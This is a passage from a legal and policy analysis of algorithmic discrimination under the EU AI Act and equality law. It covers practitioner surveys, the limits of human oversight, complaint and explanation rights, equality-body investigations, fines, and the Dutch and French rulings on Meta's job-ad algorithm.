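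In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied the same problem with a larger group. They built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act's risk categories, and 78 employees of a global company tried it. The researchers watched 11 of them classify AI projects from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone. Participants had trouble with the legal definitions and the Act's scope, but clear explanations and practical examples helped.

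This supports FRA's call for better guidance, though all the participants worked for one company with over 100,000 employees. Many of the observed projects were industrial, such as factory automation and heating control, where discrimination is rarely the main concern. A small recruitment firm might find classification harder because it has fewer lawyers, or easier because the Act mentions recruitment by name. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which came after both studies, may have cleared up some of the confusion.

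### Reliance on human oversight

Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to prevent harm. One provider in education saw no risk to fundamental rights because its system did not replace human judgement. Organisations trained staff, told them they had final responsibility, or let them ignore the system when it seemed unreliable. FRA found that in most cases it was unclear why organisations had chosen their safeguards or whether anyone had tested them.

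Some interviewees had doubts, including one who worked on a system that suggests health classifications for social insurance claims. Officially, the system only supports a human decision, but the interviewee wondered whether staff might simply accept its suggestions. If they did, the human decision would add little protection.

One measure on FRA's list is to set a system to produce more false alarms, so that staff do not trust it blindly. This might keep reviewers alert, but the system would also wrongly flag more people. If the extra false alarms fall mostly on one group, the safeguard itself could create a disparity. An organisation would have to compare false alarms across groups before using this measure.

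The agency concludes that human oversight cannot be the only safeguard, partly because the overseers can be biased too. The manual selection in the Dutch student-grant case supports this. Yet members of the public wanted a person involved. A participant in Spain accepted that police officers may be biased but still preferred to deal with a human rather than a machine. Human review may therefore be worth having even where it does not reduce discrimination, for example because it lets people explain their circumstances.

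### Surveys of practitioners

The largest recent survey is *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 185 people who work with data in 24 EU countries. Many of them work on systems that are not high-risk. Recruitment began in November 2024. The survey avoided asking directly about compliance, so that participants would have less reason to give the legally correct answer.

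When asked about problems with data quality, 30% of respondents named biased data, 43% named missing values and 41% named poor documentation. Bias could be less common than the other problems, or fewer people could be looking for it. Respondents who worked on fair representation of groups were much more likely to report biased data (the correlation was 0.58). Wang and colleagues think that teams probably adopt such practices where the problem is most visible. But teams probably also find bias because they compare groups, in which case the 30% figure is too low.

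Fairness was a relatively low priority at every stage. Respondents mentioned it 23 times for data collection, compared with 86 times for the relevance of the data. They mentioned it 34 times for data processing and 30 times for model evaluation, so those who consider fairness consider it for the model as well as the data.

The survey also gives some reason to think that legal duties can change behaviour. Work on fair representation was more strongly associated with avoiding regulatory risk (0.43) than with improving the product (0.21). Respondents who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of the rules on personal data, twice as many as those who did not. These are only correlations, and companies in closely regulated industries may have both more lawyers and better-informed engineers. Wang and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts, and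 nearly 30% of respondents worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, so small firms may know less than these figures suggest.

For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), the same team interviewed practitioners, including data scientists at banks and compliance staff at audit firms. They found that turning legal principles into engineering practice remained difficult.

*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) asked 15 people about their readiness for the Act, a sample too small for reliable percentages. Just under half spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking their obligations under laws such as the Act and the GDPR. Respondents also said that realistic customer data and well-managed evaluation data were often hard to obtain. Spending more time on compliance would not make such data easier to obtain.

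## Rulings, investigations and remedies

Suppose the CV-screening tool rejects a woman who once took a career break. If neither the software firm nor the retail chain looked for bias, she will have to challenge the decision herself, which she can do in several ways.

| Option | What she could obtain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority under Article 85 of the AI Act | An investigation of the firm or the chain | No compensation and no right to a decision |
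| Request for an explanation under Article 86 | The tool's role in her rejection and the main reasons for it | No figures on other applicants |
| Claim under equality law | Compensation | She must first show facts that suggest discrimination |
| Complaint to an equality body | Advice, and in some countries an investigation or ruling | Powers vary, and many rulings are not binding |

### Complaints and explanations under the Act

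Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act's rules can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a trade union could complain. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not require it to investigate each one.

Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer when a high-risk system on the Annex III list contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The woman might learn that her score was decisive and that gaps in employment lowered it. She could use this to argue that the criterion puts women at a disadvantage, but the chain would not have to tell her how many men and women passed.

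The GDPR gives a similar right when a computer makes the decision alone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data. A company that claims trade secrets must show them to the court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

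The July 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 85 and 86 are in another chapter and have applied since 2 August 2026, so people can already complain about a prohibited practice, for instance. However, the rules that define high-risk systems were postponed, so it is doubtful whether the woman could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

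Some tools will be exempt from the main duties even after that date. According to Recital 39 of the amendment, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties begin may keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. A firm could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without examining its training data. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

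Neither Article 85 nor Article 86 provides compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under it.

### Who has to prove what

Equality law provides for compensation, but the burden of proof shifts to the defendant only once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination. Claimants will rarely have such facts. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020) that even the organisation that made the decision may be unaware of a disparity.

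The Court of Justice has made the first step somewhat easier. In *Danfoss* (1989), an employer's pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell why they earned what they did. The Court held that if women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. Courts could well treat an opaque hiring tool the same way, but a woman challenging one would still need figures showing a gap between women and men.

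In *Meister* (2012), the Court added that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. The chain could probably avoid that inference by giving her the short explanation that Article 86 requires. The new right might therefore slightly weaken her position in court if the explanation contains nothing useful.

### What equality bodies can obtain

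Every member state must have an equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. These bodies could use Article 77 of the Act to get the figures that individual claimants lack. The article allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain any documentation that companies create or keep under the Act, if the bodies need it for their work. If the documentation is not enough to determine whether someone has violated fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested.

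*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, describes these powers as potentially very strong. Only bodies that a government has named for this purpose can use them. It is also unclear whether equality bodies can obtain the documentation of general-purpose models, which goes to the AI Office and national authorities.

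Under the original Article 77, an equality body could ask a company for documents directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. According to Recital 36 of the amendment, the equality body should now send its request to that authority, which should respond without undue delay. The change may help a small equality body that does not know which company holds a document, but it makes the body dependent on another agency's staff and priorities. The amendment does not affect other powers, so an equality body that can question employers directly under national law may still do so.

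### An investigation from start to finish

Suppose an equality body takes up the woman's complaint once the high-risk duties apply. It obtains the software firm's technical documentation and follows Mittelstadt's guide.

The provider of an AI tool sets both its intended purpose and its expected accuracy. Mittelstadt gives the example of a skin cancer test that works badly on darker skin. The provider could describe it as a test for people with lighter skin, or declare a lower expected accuracy for everyone else. Either way, the test would appear to work as intended. Investigators should instead ask whether the provider has developed a comparably accurate test for people with darker skin.

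Mittelstadt goes further, arguing that the Act effectively holds providers only to standards they set themselves. This is somewhat overstated, because an authority can find that the data do not represent the people the system is meant to be used on. But the provider decides who those people are, so the warning is useful.

The investigators then read how the firm collected, labelled and cleaned its data, and find that the labels are the chain's past hiring decisions. They also check whether incomplete records, which the firm may have discarded, were more common among women.

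The results of the firm's bias tests come next. Mittelstadt advises equality bodies to question how a provider has defined the groups, because broad groups can hide a disparity. In this invented example, the firm compared applicants by sex and by ethnic origin, but not by the two combined.

| Applicants who passed | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 189 of 450 (42%) | 171 of 450 (38%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
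| Ethnic minority | 10 of 50 (20%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 39 of 100 (39%) |
| All | 199 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 399 of 1,000 (40%) |

The firm could report almost equal pass rates for women and men, and for the minority and the majority, even though minority women passed only half as often as applicants overall.

If the firm has already corrected a disparity, the investigators should find out how. Mittelstadt warns of "levelling down", closing a gap by making the system worse for the group it served better. For example, the firm could have equalised the pass rates by rejecting more of the qualified men without accepting any more women.

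The documents may not contain all the information the equality body needs. For example, the firm might have reported pass rates for a threshold that 40% of men reach, while the chain interviews only the top 5% of applicants. The equality body could then send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request to test the tool at the higher threshold. It would need the authority's help because it usually has no access to the tool or its full results.

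If the authority finds that the tool breaches the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. This protects future applicants, but the woman would still have to negotiate with the chain or sue it.

Mittelstadt expects bias test results to help establish a presumption of discrimination. They would be strong evidence, but Article 77 subjects the documents containing them to the Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets. The Act does not specify whether an equality body may pass these documents to a claimant or use them in open court. National procedural law will probably decide this. In a country with strict rules, the woman might know that results supporting her claim exist but be unable to use them.

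### Fines and the AI Office

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. The limit is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most duties on providers and deployers, including the provider's duties under Article 10. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms. A software firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for ignoring its data duties. That may be less than the cost of having assessors relabel ten years of applications, and an order to withdraw the product would probably concern the firm more.

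The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is not among the duties that carry the €15 million fine limit. A fine for a public hospital that skipped the assessment would depend on national rules, and member states also decide whether and to what extent authorities can fine public bodies.

The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. For these systems, the AI Office can now act on an Article 85 complaint, inspect premises and order a company to explain its system. It can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions not listed in Article 99. It can also enforce an order with daily penalties of up to 5% of a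 company's average daily turnover.

National authorities still supervise employers that buy such a system. If the chain had bought its tool from a large model developer, the woman might have to complain to the AI Office about the tool and to a national authority about the chain. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must answer within four months, but the amendment sets no deadline for answering individual complaints.

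### Facebook's job advertisements

Two equality bodies have ruled on the algorithm that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to decide who sees a job advertisement. Global Witness, a campaign group, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, filed the first complaint in 2023. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, an announcement by their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that 97% of the people shown an advertisement for receptionists were women and 96% of those shown one for mechanics were men.

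Global Witness had placed advertisements for real jobs in several countries, including the Netherlands and France. Across these countries combined, men saw 90.9% of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs and women saw 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The combined figures do not show the exact skew in the Netherlands, but they are hard to explain by chance or by the number of men and women online. An imbalance in those numbers would have skewed all the advertisements towards the same sex.

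Meta acknowledged that its algorithm can use data on users' gender and, according to MediaLaws, did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The algorithm learns from what users click on. If women click less often on advertisements for mechanic jobs, it will show them fewer, and women who would have applied may never learn of the jobs.

The complaint was about the audience that Meta's own algorithm selects, so it is not answered by Meta's public statements that advertisers may not target job advertisements by gender. Facebook responded to a similar complaint in Britain by saying that its system tries to show people the advertisements "they will be most interested in", as quoted by Global Witness. This is a better argument, because showing relevant advertisements is a legitimate aim, but Meta would also have to show that it could not achieve this with less harm to either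 sex.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* translates the central finding as "prohibited discrimination on the grounds of gender when showing advertisements for vacancies". Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm* summarises the reasoning:

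1. Offering job advertisements on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate when it provides that service.
2. Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect discrimination.
3. Meta failed to rebut this presumption.
4. Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm reinforces stereotypes and to counteract them, and it did not show that it had done so.

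The EU directive on sex discrimination in goods and services excludes the content of advertising. This did not rule out the case, because the Institute applied Dutch law and the complaint concerned who saw the advertisements, not their wording. The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, but the finding concerns only sex. The Institute's decisions are not legally binding, so it could not force Meta to change the algorithm.

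The Defender of Rights, the French equality body, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* names the complainants as Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. Kumararajah writes in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that Meta had three months to outline corrective measures. Meta publicly rejected the ruling in early November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender of Rights is not a court either and mainly makes recommendations.

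The French decision classifies the discrimination as indirect, even though its finding that the system treats users "differently because of their gender" (as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) is close to the definition of direct discrimination. If Meta's algorithm uses a person's recorded sex to predict what they will click on, a court might well find direct discrimination, and Meta could not then rely on the general defence of justification.

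These decisions are good evidence that a company can break equality law through the way its algorithm distributes opportunities, but weaker evidence of the technical cause. Because Meta had to rebut the presumption of discrimination, the Dutch Institute did not need to establish whether the skew came from data on gender, users' clicks or both. This makes it easier for complainants to succeed but leaves developers with less information about what to fix.

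The AI Act would probably treat this use as high-risk, since Annex III lists systems for placing targeted job advertisements. Meta might reply that it built the algorithm for advertisements of all kinds. If the Act's duties applied, searching the training data for errors would achieve little, because the data records real clicks. The provisions on design choices, feedback loops and monitoring after sale would be more relevant. The duty to monitor for stereotyping that the Dutch Institute identified is more specific than the general monitoring duty in Article 72.

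### Other decisions on algorithms

A few other European cases concern simpler systems. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused a man credit based on a statistical score. The score used sex, age, native language and place of residence, and he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a €100,000 fine if the lender continued.

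In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo. Its algorithm gave riders lower priority in choosing shifts if they missed one without cancelling in time, even when they were on strike or ill. The court awarded €50,000 to the trade unions that had sued. The problem was a rule that ignored riders' reasons for being absent, which did not require biased training data.

Equality law can also apply to systems that the Act barely regulates, such as dating apps, which are not on its high-risk list. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) discusses a 2023 decision by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on the dating app Breeze. The Institute held that Breeze would not be discriminating if it took measures to prevent its algorithm from disadvantaging users of non-Dutch origin or with dark skin. A company is therefore allowed to adjust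 an algorithm to protect a disadvantaged group, and may even be required to.

In an interim judgment in August 2025, a Dutch court ordered a human rights impact assessment of a foreign ministry system for allocating short-stay visas, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Netherlands 2025*. The court made no finding of discrimination, but its order shows that a court can require something similar to the Act's impact assessment before that duty takes effect.

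### Breach as evidence and compliance as a defence

No court has yet had to decide how a breach of Article 10 affects a discrimination claim. If an authority finds that the software firm never examined its data for bias, this does not prove that the tool disadvantages women, because the data may be unbiased anyway. The firm also committed the breach, but the woman is suing the chain. A court should therefore hesitate to presume discrimination from the breach alone.

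The breach would matter much more if she also had figures showing a gap in pass rates. The chain would then have to show that the tool was an appropriate and necessary way to find good managers, which is difficult if nobody checked what it had learned. The type of breach also matters, because a missing form proves little, while a test report showing that the firm knew of a disparity and sold the tool unchanged could be very damaging.

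If the firm did comply with Article 10, this could help the chain justify indirect discrimination, provided the firm's documents show that it tried other targets and models and found none that worked as well with less harm. Compliance does not disprove a measured disparity or excuse direct discrimination.

The Court of Justice took a similar approach to an employer's own policies in *Asociația Accept* (2013), a case about a football club and sexual orientation. It held that a recruitment policy designed to ensure equal treatment could help rebut a presumption of discrimination. Compliance with Article 10 seems comparable, since it also shows that someone took precautions. In both cases, the court would still have to look at what happened to the applicants. Mittelstadt likewise advises equality bodies to make their own assessment even if a provider has followed a harmonised standard, because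 the standards are unlikely to define which disparities are illegal.

The chain also cannot escape liability by saying it trusted the firm, because equality law does not require fault. It might be able to recover the compensation from the firm under their contract. That could eventually give employers a reason to demand better test results before they buy.

### Why there are so few rulings

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) repeats an earlier European study's finding that there has been little litigation specifically about algorithmic discrimination. In one case, claimants complained of discrimination, but the complaint played no significant role in the judgment. Courts disagreed about whether people's need for information should prevail over companies' trade secrets. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since partly addressed this conflict for fully automated decisions.

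The small number of rulings is poor evidence that discrimination is rare. A woman who never saw an advertisement for a mechanic could not have complained about it. Global Witness noticed the skew because it had placed the advertisements itself and could see who received them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used a computer program in the 1980s that had learned to mark down women and people with an immigrant background. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality investigated because two doctors at the school reported the program, not because rejected applicants had detected the bias.

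Even an applicant who suspects discrimination may find that a claim is not worth the cost. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice allowed member states to cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway. Most people rejected by a screening tool are in that position, because many applicants compete for each job. Complaints by equality bodies and campaign groups are therefore especially important, since a biased tool can disadvantage thousands of people without giving any one of them much reason to sue.
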